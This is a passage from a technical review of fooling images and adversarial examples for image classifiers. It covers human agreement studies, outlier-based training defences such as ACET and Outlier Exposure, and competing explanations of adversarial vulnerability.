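The same evolutionary search therefore produces some images that people can decipher and others that they can't. Zhou and Firestone had expected this mixture, and for three of their 48 images the assigned label did worse than a random one. They used the images printed in Nguyen and colleagues' paper, so their own bias did not affect the selection, but the printed images may not be a random sample of what the search produced. Agreement also varied widely among the 48. One image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, while 21 images were at or below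 chance in the 48-label task.

### Images on which agreement vanished

People found it much harder to predict the labels of images evolved against a digit classifier than those of the ImageNet images. Given ten labels to choose from, they picked the classifier's label about 26% of the time for the ImageNet images. For the digit images, they picked it 13.5% of the time with the CPPN encoding and 10.4% with the direct encoding, where chance is 10%. People also generally preferred to answer "0" or "1", which may account for much of the 13.5%.

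Dujmović and colleagues then generated their own images of static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient in small steps until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave a chosen class more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images beside photographs of the class and tried to pick the one the network had assigned to it. They agreed with the network at the chance rate of one in three, and no image was matched significantly more often than that.

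This is the clearest evidence that a network can label an image with near certainty when people see no trace of the class in it. The cause is less clear. Zhou and Firestone had argued that some adversarial patterns are too fine for the human eye, which would be a limit of eyesight rather than a difference in how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on images whose colour or viewing angle has changed, and people can see those changes. That is a good argument about networks in general, but it doesn't rule out eyesight as the explanation for this static.

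The reviewers also objected that if ResNet-18 could not recognize the static made for AlexNet either, people's failure would not set them apart from networks. Dujmović and colleagues responded with a new experiment on images that each fool many networks. From 10,000 evolved images, they excluded any that looked like real examples of the class they were labeled as, and selected 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.6%.

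People predicted the labels well above chance when the alternatives were random, but below chance when the alternatives were based on names that 20 other people had suggested for the images. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen network and person agreed about 10% of the time. People agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the networks.

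According to what Zhou and Firestone call the "knowable noise" conjecture, an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class, provided that the noise is visible, the images also fool other networks, and the network under attack is about as accurate as people. The 20 images resemble their labels more than they resemble random labels, as the conjecture predicts, but they resemble other things more than either.

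### Whether the original conclusion survives

eLife, the journal that published the second study, lists Firestone as one of its reviewers, and the longest set of comments defends the 2019 paper from the inside. The editor's summary of the reviews asked Dujmović and colleagues directly whether their reanalysis still supported Zhou and Firestone's modest conclusion, that people can predict machine errors better than researchers had assumed.

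The long review compares the dispute to a diet trial. Showing that 95% of dieters lost some weight, however little, is enough to refute the claim that the diet is totally ineffective, but measuring how effective it is requires the average loss. On this view, the share of people who performed above chance was the right measure for refuting "totally unrecognizable", and the low average agreement does not contradict that refutation. The review also quotes Nguyen as writing that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

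Dujmović and colleagues accept that agreement was above chance in all the original experiments. They point out, however, that Nguyen's paper claimed only that it was possible to produce totally unrecognizable images, which their own static images confirm. They also argue that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than the modest conclusion, for instance by writing of "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". Zhou and Firestone had already softened their wording before publication, dropping the "far" from their 2018 preprint's description of human intuition as a "far more reliable guide" than people had imagined.

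Both groups' analyses support the modest conclusion for the images that Zhou and Firestone used. The evidence that people and networks share deeper features is much weaker. It rests mainly on the comparison with AlexNet's second choice, where average agreement was 61.6% and the alternative label may have been easy to rule out.

### Guessing, naming and seeing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three abilities as one: guessing the network's label when told to, choosing the same label as one's own for the image, and seeing the object in it.

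The evidence that people can guess the labels is good as long as the images come from the CPPN encoding and the alternative labels are random. The "What is this?" experiment comes closest to testing whether people would choose the label themselves. They chose it about 10% of the time, and for 79% of the images the most common human answer was something else. The blog post suggests a simpler explanation for the nearly identical results under the two sets of instructions, which is that people may have been saying what the image looked like to them in both cases, without reasoning about a machine.

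In all of these tasks, people had to pick from a list and could not answer "nothing". Zhou and Firestone regard this as fair because the network cannot decline to answer either. They compare fooling images to a cloud that looks like a dog but does not appear to be one. People can make this distinction, but a classifier can only report which of its labels fits best.

Zhou and Firestone themselves think it unlikely that people spontaneously recognized the objects in most of the images. In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked 200 people to rate their confidence after every answer. The ratings for CPPN images, static and digits were all far below the network's 99.6%. Borji's pilot, which did offer "cannot tell" as an answer, provides similar evidence.

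Zhou and Firestone suggest that a crowd might look as confident as a network if each person's answer counted as a vote and the votes went through a softmax. The result depends almost entirely on how the votes are scaled. In the static experiment, 29% of 167 people is about 48 votes, which leaves about 17 for each of the other seven images if the rest split evenly. Softmax gives the leading image nearly 100% when applied to those counts but about 15% when applied to the shares (0.29 against 0.10), and neither figure measures how sure any one person was.

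People can guess an image's label from a short list without recognizing the image, so most of the tested images, though not the chain-link fence, still count as fooling images.

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) similarly write that anticipating a network's response to an adversarial pattern is "very different from being susceptible" to it. Someone can guess that a machine will call red stitching a baseball without mistaking the stitching for a baseball, so a correct guess in these experiments doesn't show that the person shares the machine's mistake.

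A ResNet-50 labels a photograph of bananas "African crocodile" after a change of at most 1% of the brightness range in each pixel. Wichmann and Geirhos offer the testable conjecture that no change this small could make people call the bananas a crocodile, even if "banana" and "crocodile" were the only two answers, provided they could look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. In experiments with brief displays, people do respond slightly to somewhat larger perturbations, but those experiments used similar pairs such as cats and dogs.

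### Controversial stimuli, metamers and ambiguous digits

The dispute over chance levels and alternatives shows that people's agreement with a single network is hard to interpret. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed comparing networks with each other instead. Their search starts from noise, like many searches for fooling images, but it adjusts the image until two networks confidently disagree about it. People's answers can then be used to test both networks, even if the researcher doesn't know a correct label. If one network labels the image "3" and the other labels it "7", a person's answer of "7" is evidence against the first network as a model of human vision, and an answer other than "3" or "7" is evidence against both.

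The comparison shows only which of two networks matches people better, and that network may still be a poor model of them. When people see nothing in an image, their answers may be scattered and favour neither network.

Researchers use model metamers to test the internal layers of a network. They record the activity that a photograph causes in one layer, then search for a different image that causes the same activity there. Later layers then respond identically to both images. If people recognized objects the way the network does, the second image should look to them like the same kind of object as the first.

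*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to models of vision and hearing. Wichmann and Geirhos report that, for images, people could recognize metamers made from a network's early layers, but metamers from later layers no longer looked to them like the originals. This test is more informative than comparing labels, because a network can give a fooling image and a photograph the same label through different internal processing. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses feedback from human observers to guide the search for metamers.

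Wei, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) that images generated with the help of classifiers can also change what people report seeing. They generated handwritten digits that lie between two classes, for instance by steering one classifier towards "3" and another towards "7". A diffusion model kept the images close to real handwriting. After exclusions, the data covered 116,715 trials in which 246 people labelled 19,943 of these images, choosing freely among the ten digits. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, though people often agreed on which one.

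This is largely due to the diffusion model, which had learned from real digits what a 3 or a 7 looks like. The classifiers' uncertainty was a poor predictor of human disagreement. For one classifier, a VGG network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08. Training the network on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

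## Training on rubbish and outliers

People can see that a fooling image belongs to none of the available classes, and a network might learn to do the same from examples. Engineers who built digit readers had this idea long before 2014. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) used the term "rubbish", which later work on fooling images adopted.

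An even older method changes only the softmax. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe how Matan and colleagues added a constant to the denominator in 1990:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(α) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The constant α acts as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above", and is the same for every input. It makes the output depend partly on the overall level of the logits, which softmax normally discards. With α = 0, logits of (10, 5, 0) still give a top probability of 0.993, but logits of (−100, −105, −110), for which ordinary softmax gives the same probabilities, give practically zero. This helps only when all the logits are low, and a search for fooling images can get around it by raising the logit of its chosen class.

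### An extra class or equal probabilities

With rubbish in the training set, the network can learn for itself which inputs to reject. One design adds a rubbish class, which has its own learned logit and is number K + 1 after the K real classes. The loss for a rubbish image x is

L(x) = −log pₖ₊₁(x), with k = K

which is zero when the rubbish class gets all the probability. The other design keeps the K real classes and asks for equal probabilities:

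L(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If one class gets 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, the loss is 6.12. In both designs, the loss for real images is still the usual −log p_y(x), where y is the correct label.

A rubbish class lets the network reject an image, but it puts static, stripes and unfamiliar animals under a single label. Dhamija and colleagues see this as a handicap, because the network must map all these inputs to one region of its feature space, even those that share features with a real class. Training the network to give all K classes equal probability on rubbish images doesn't require those images to have anything in common. However, confidence can't fall below 1/K, so the user still needs a threshold for rejecting inputs.

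### Retraining on evolved images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the extra class on MNIST. They evolved CPPN images to fool LeNet, put 6,000 of them in an eleventh class, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. Half of these images came from the first generation of a run and half from the last. They then evolved images to fool the new network, added 1,000 of those to the eleventh class, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks, including the original.

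The search still found fooling images after retraining. For 12 of the 14 retrained networks, the median confidence in newly evolved images was above 97%. The fourth and seventh networks in the series had lower medians, 72.5% and 76.1%, but the next network's median was above 97% both times. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the last network's training set, and its median was still 99.15%. Its error rate on real digits was 0.95%, almost the same as the original network's 0.94%.

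For a single round of retraining on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class of 9,000 CPPN images. They made it about seven times as large as an ordinary class because retraining had not prevented fooling without this imbalance. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

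When tested on 70 recognizable CPPN pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder, the retrained ImageNet network put 45 of them in the fooling class, although its training set had included no pictures like them. It had apparently learned to detect the general style of CPPN images rather than the absence of a recognizable object. This would make new CPPN images easy to reject, but it gives no reason to expect the network to reject static or images in any other style.

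Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 10,000 training images in the fooling class. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 90.8% → 84.0% | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 75.4% |
| Direct, extended | 99.9% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 99.5% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.9% → 97.2% | 98.0% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

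SPOOF had 150,000 queries per class against the retrained networks and 50,000 against the originals, so the results in its row are not directly comparable. The other searches had the same number of queries before and after retraining, and retraining made little difference to most of them.

The most likely reason for the contrast with 2014 is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the logit of the new class was a weighted sum of features learned from photographs. If a fooling image produces nearly the same features as a photograph of a baseball, no set of weights in the last layer can separate the two. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, which took about ten days on one graphics processor and allowed it to learn features specific to CPPN images. The clearest comparison is for CPPN images on AlexNet, where the median fell by 76 percentage points in 2014 and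 by 7 in 2025. Other training details also differed, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.

ResNet-50 under direct encoding was the exception, with a drop from 79.5% to 2.6%. Its existing features must already have distinguished evolved static from photographs well enough for the new last layer to tell them apart. Retraining did not protect ResNet-50 against SPOOF in this way. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their results support this only for retraining the last layer, and even then not for ResNet-50 under direct encoding.

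### Training on noise and on the worst inputs near it

Noise seems an easier kind of rubbish to learn, since a program can generate as much of it as training requires. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reports training a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without affecting its accuracy on clean images. But a single step of the fast gradient sign method, applied to a noise image, could still fool the network.

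Hein and colleagues developed two training methods that differ in how they deal with this problem. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + λ · E[log maxₖ pₖ(Z)]

The first term is the usual loss on the N training images. The second is the average logarithm of the network's confidence on random noise images, where Z is one such image and E denotes the average. For ten classes, this logarithm is 0 at full confidence and −2.30 at 10% confidence. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise.

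The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces the second term with

λ · E[max log maxₖ pₖ(u)]

where the outer maximum is over all images u that differ from Z by at most 0.3 in every pixel value. At each training step, 40 gradient steps look for the image near Z with the highest confidence, and the network then learns to lower its confidence in that image. This is adversarial training with low confidence as the target instead of an original label.

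The table shows the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimized for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classroom photographs | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

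CEDA reduced confidence in noise to the lowest possible value, but a 200-step search near the same noise raised it back to 0.985. With ACET, confidence after the search was only 0.112. The results were similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but on MNIST CEDA was enough, with a mean confidence of 0.102 in optimized noise. Neither method reduced accuracy much. ACET also lowered confidence in small-perturbation adversarial examples, although it was not trained on any.

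The search in the third row used five times as many steps as the one in training, but it stayed within the same distance of the same kind of noise, so it tests ACET on the region that ACET trains on. In the last two rows, the model's confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things hardly changed, so the training had little effect outside that region.

The scaling experiment on uniform noise went further outside that region. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. After clipping, normally trained networks still gave nearly all the images more than 95% confidence. With ACET the share was 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but 50.2% on SVHN.

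The SVHN result is a failure on valid images. At a factor of 49.8, about 98% of the values are at full brightness after clipping, so a typical image is almost entirely white. Such images are far from the smoothed noise in the training set, and the network was confident about half of them.

### Photographs as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of photographs as outliers instead of noise. Their method, Outlier Exposure, adds the equal-probability loss for these outliers to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.5 in the image experiments. They mostly fine-tuned networks they had already trained. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small pictures, with the CIFAR images removed.

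They used the networks as OOD detectors, treating low confidence as the sign of an outlier, and tested them on noise, textures and photographs from other collections. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random image from the known classes. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The other measure was the false alarm rate, here the share of known-class images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

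| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (types of scene) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. A network that classifies house numbers became better at detecting emojis after training with natural images as outliers. Training with outliers from the start worked even better than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the false alarm rate to 6.2%. It also lowered the classification error to 4.3%, from 5.2% for a normally trained network.

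However, the choice of outliers mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. More varied outliers improved detection up to a point, as measured by average precision, which is more sensitive than AUROC when outliers are rare. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers scored 78.5%, and one trained with 30 scored 85.1%, but using 50 added only 0.2 points.

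Outliers close to the known classes remained hard to detect. For a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as the test outliers, AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. Some noise also remained hard to detect, which matters more for fooling images. The Tiny ImageNet detector had an AUROC of at least 0.979 on every set of photographs, but only 0.765 on Gaussian noise and 0.651 on images in which each value is randomly one of two extremes. A score that uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest raised the Gaussian figure to 0.971, so the network's output had changed for this noise in a way not visible in the largest probability alone.

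Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a rejection class and found it less competitive than equal probabilities, though they give no figures.

### Background classes and small features

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers in the neighbouring field of object detection use the same idea and call it background modelling. Programs that find objects in photographs have to examine many regions that contain no object of interest, so their classifiers usually have a background class.

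Dhamija and colleagues compared a background class with the equal-probability loss, which they call the Entropic Open-Set loss. They also proposed an extension, the Objectosphere loss. Let F(x) be the list of features from which the last layer computes the logits, and ‖F(x)‖ its length. The extension adds

λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for a known image, and λ · ‖F(x)‖² for an outlier

The first expression penalizes known images whose feature vectors are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and the second pushes the feature vectors of outliers towards zero. If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, and softmax then gives every class the same probability.

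In one experiment, the known classes were MNIST digits, the training outliers were handwritten letters, and the test outliers were characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. In two others, the known classes were from CIFAR-10 and the training outliers came from half of the CIFAR-100 categories. The test outliers were the other half of those categories in one experiment and house numbers in the other. The table gives the share of known images that a network still classifies correctly when its threshold lets through one outlier in 1,000.

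| Training | Devanagari | Other CIFAR-100 classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| Background class | 44.0% | 16.0% | 30.2% |
| Equal probabilities | 87.5% | 17.8% | 23.4% |
| Objectosphere | 91.1% | 18.7% | 33.9% |

Training for equal probabilities on outliers clearly beat using a background class on the Devanagari characters but not on colour photographs. On house numbers, it did worse than training without outliers. Multiplying the confidence by the feature length improved the Objectosphere results to 25.8% and 39.0% in the last two columns, but a user who wanted so few errors would still have to reject most CIFAR-10 photographs.

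The choice of training outliers again affected the result. Using letters as outliers when training a digit network protected it against CIFAR images, but using CIFAR images did not protect it against letters. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this to the letters' similarity to digits. CIFAR photographs are so different from digits that the network can reject them without learning much about the shape of a digit.

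Small features rule out high confidence, because without constant terms the gap between any two logits is at most proportional to ‖F(x)‖. A search for a fooling image would therefore have to find an input with large features. It might well succeed, since Kang and colleagues saw features grow when they optimized perturbations of digits. Dhamija's tests used ordinary characters and photographs, so they don't show whether such a search would work.

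### Synthesized outliers

Another option is to generate the outliers. In an early version by Lee and colleagues, a generator produces images near the classifier's boundaries while the classifier learns to give them low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, where it raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the same network on real photographs then raised AUROC to 0.972.

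Later methods choose the outliers more deliberately. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) summarizes VOS, which estimates how the features of each known class are distributed and samples feature vectors from the unlikely regions. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) presents Dream-OOD, which uses a diffusion model to turn such samples into realistic images. The aim is to get outliers just beyond the edge of the known classes, because these are the most useful for training but are hard to describe in words.

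*BOOD* (2025) also creates outlier features and decodes them into images with a diffusion model. Its training loss uses an energy score based on the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. A small network turns this score into a probability that the image is from a known class, and the loss penalizes low probabilities for real images and high probabilities for synthetic outliers. The classifier therefore learns from the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

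These methods are still limited by what the generator can produce. *GOOD* (2025), which uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards outliers, says that the diffusion model's learned distribution limits the variety of those outliers. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise calls sampling diverse and representative outliers a key challenge. A diffusion model trained to make realistic pictures seems unlikely to produce many black images with scattered dots.

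### Recent benchmarks and the outliers they leave out

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 confirm that Outlier Exposure often helps and that its benefits depend on the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most collections of unfamiliar classes but not for MNIST digits, probably because the digits look so different from natural images. When the classes were familiar but the images' appearance had changed, accuracy was more than 10% lower than with standard training, a drop that did not appear on ordinary test images.

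Near outliers also remain difficult to detect. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as training outliers. Outlier Exposure reached an average AUROC of 0.858 on other datasets. The paper's own variant made fewer errors at a strict threshold but had a lower AUROC of 0.808.

One explanation is that a network can learn to recognize which dataset an image comes from instead of what the image shows. *Predictive Sample Assignment* describes this as overfitting to differences between datasets, and the CPPN class in the 2014 experiment may be an early example. *BootOOD* (2025) says that making one classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy on the known classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors on plant diseases, treats an explicit outlier class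 as a kind of upper bound on performance when training includes labelled examples of the expected outliers.

Someone searching for fooling images can use kinds that the training did not anticipate. Most of the losses in this section are averages over sampled outliers, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose a ten-class network gives 10% confidence to all noise images except one in a million, which gets 99%. Its average confidence on noise is still about 10%, and a test on 10,000 random images would probably miss the failure. A search can still find one of the exceptions by following small rises in confidence.

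ACET narrows this gap by training on the worst image it can find, but only within a fixed distance of each noise sample. A larger training set can't include all the remaining images. SPOOF changed about 630 of the 50,176 pixels in a typical image for ResNet-50, and there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose those positions, even before choosing colours. The network therefore has to generalize from a tiny fraction of the possible images, and a search succeeds if it finds just one on which the network generalizes wrongly.

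## Whether fooling images and small perturbations share one cause

ACET takes a method developed against small perturbations and applies it to noise images. If fooling images and small perturbations have the same cause, training that removes one failure should also reduce the other. Three explanations lead to different predictions about whether it does.

In the linear account, the cause is the way a network adds up contributions from a very large number of pixels. In the features account, networks learn patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. In the coverage account, the training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and training does not determine what the network does elsewhere.

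| Account | Fooling images | Small perturbations | Effect of curing one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Large changes along the weights produce extreme logits | Tiny changes to many pixels add up | A less linear network resists both |
| Features | The image contains predictive patterns that people don't recognize | The change adds or removes such patterns | A network that ignores the patterns resists both |
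| Coverage | Training never penalized high confidence there | No explanation unless untrained regions lie very close to real images | Little effect on the other |

### Tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a single weighted sum of n pixel values, w · x, and allow each value to change by at most ε. The most effective change adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. The sum then grows by

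ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the total change grows in proportion to their number.

An ImageNet picture has n = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average magnitude m of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, or one brightness step, the sum changes by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.015, so matching the signs to those of the weights makes the change about 388 times larger. If the sum is one class's lead over another in a two-class problem, a change of 5.9 can turn 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one.

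Pixels in a fooling image can change by more than one brightness step. Starting from mid-grey, each can move by half the brightness range, which changes the sum by about 753 with the same weights. This produces a picture of black and white dots that follow the signs of the weights. Such a picture can be meaningless to people even when the model is very simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the signs of its weights did not visibly resemble the difference between the digits. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range according to those signs raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

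"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a plot in which both failures appear along a single line. It shows a maxout network's ten logits as the fast gradient sign perturbation is added to an MNIST image of a 4 at many different strengths, both negative and positive. The network gives the correct label only in a short stretch around the original image. Adversarial examples lie on either side of that stretch, and further out the image becomes unrecognizable. The logits follow nearly straight lines throughout, so the gaps between them keep widening and the predictions become extreme. On this line, a fooling image is an adversarial example with a larger perturbation. However, the plot covers only one digit and one network, along a direction that the researchers chose because it causes errors.

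The linear account also explains why different models make the same mistakes, if they all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits to mislead a maxout network, then examined the ones that a second model also got wrong. Softmax regression, which is linear before the softmax, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Another experiment supported the claim that perturbations with random signs cancel out. Training a maxout network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel left its error rate on adversarial digits at 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training.

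### How straight the path to an adversarial example is

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its regions, and their algorithm finds every border between regions along a given line. They applied it to lines from test images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method. If the network were linear along the whole line, the line would cross no borders.

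The lines crossed many borders, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, though for a quarter of the images it was 0.99 or less. Crossing a border might not matter if the gradient hardly changed, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250%. They conclude that the assumption behind the linear account is false.

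The measurements refute the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. But the εmn argument can still hold when the logits are quite nonlinear between the two images, provided that most of the small changes keep moving the logits in the same direction. A gradient error of 250% could mean that the slope reverses, which would undermine the argument, or that it gets steeper, which would make the attack stronger.

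Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer linear pieces along these lines. This can fit with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that vulnerable networks are too linear, although the two seem to conflict. Their objection was that a linear model can't stay constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A network that is nearly flat around each image would resist small changes and would also have few borders between linear pieces there.

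Theoretical results give the looser version some support. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the statement in its title by showing that most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar claim about convolutional networks. The result for random networks is also a problem for the features account, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about images. Vulnerability to small changes therefore cannot always depend on learned features.

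### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

The features account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f(x) of the image, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of

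min over δ of y · f(x + δ)

is also positive, where δ is any change the attacker may make. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it has no reason to prefer robust features.

To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image with that label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

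| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with a fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most persuasive. If all dogs carry the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, must therefore come from the perturbations. The random-label result is slightly weaker evidence, because a perturbation can also add a little of what people would recognize as the new class.

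Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, using an adversarially trained classifier to construct images that kept mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some resistance to attack. When they built the images with an ordinary classifier instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. Li and Li (2024) offer a possible mechanism in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They prove that, for a simplified kind of structured data, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training suppresses it and strengthens the robust one.

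Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not cover every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere. This interference would be a property of the network, unlike non-robust features, which are a property of the data.

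Some perturbations contain features that people can recognize. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations of the same image for 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the image for each network, and averaged the results. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the original image's class from a list of 20 correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A separate network, VGG-16, identified the class from about 5% of single-network perturbations and between 38% and 56% of averaged ones.

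People mostly saw the original object with its brightness pattern inverted. Adding this inverted pattern to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object, which removes evidence for the right class. Fooling images cannot work this way, because they contain no object to hide. The attacks in these tests aimed for any wrong label. Menn and colleagues report that attacks aimed at a particular label more often add features of that class, which is closer to what a search for a fooling image does.

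### Class information in noise and in scattered pixels

If fooling images contain predictive patterns, a network should be able to learn about real images from unrecognizable ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this kind for two classes and a network with one hidden layer. The training images must be nearly orthogonal, which means that the products x · x′ between different images are close to zero. After long training, the network's decision for an input z then depends only on the sign of

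Σₙ λₙyₙ(xₙ · z)

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label (1 or −1), and λₙ is a positive weight. This is a linear classifier whose weights are a sum of the training images, with those of one class added and those of the other subtracted. The most effective small perturbation points along the same sum. It looks like noise because it mixes so many images, but it contains information about both classes.

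Kumano and colleagues then replaced the photographs with uniform noise. They gave each noise image a random label, added the perturbation for that label, and considered a new network trained only on these images. The noise is different in each image and unrelated to the labels, so its influence grows roughly with the square root of the number of images. The perturbations all reflect the same distinction between labels, so their influence grows in proportion to the number of images. With 10,000 images, the growth factor is about 100 for the noise and 10,000 for the perturbations. The new network can therefore classify real images accurately without having seen any.

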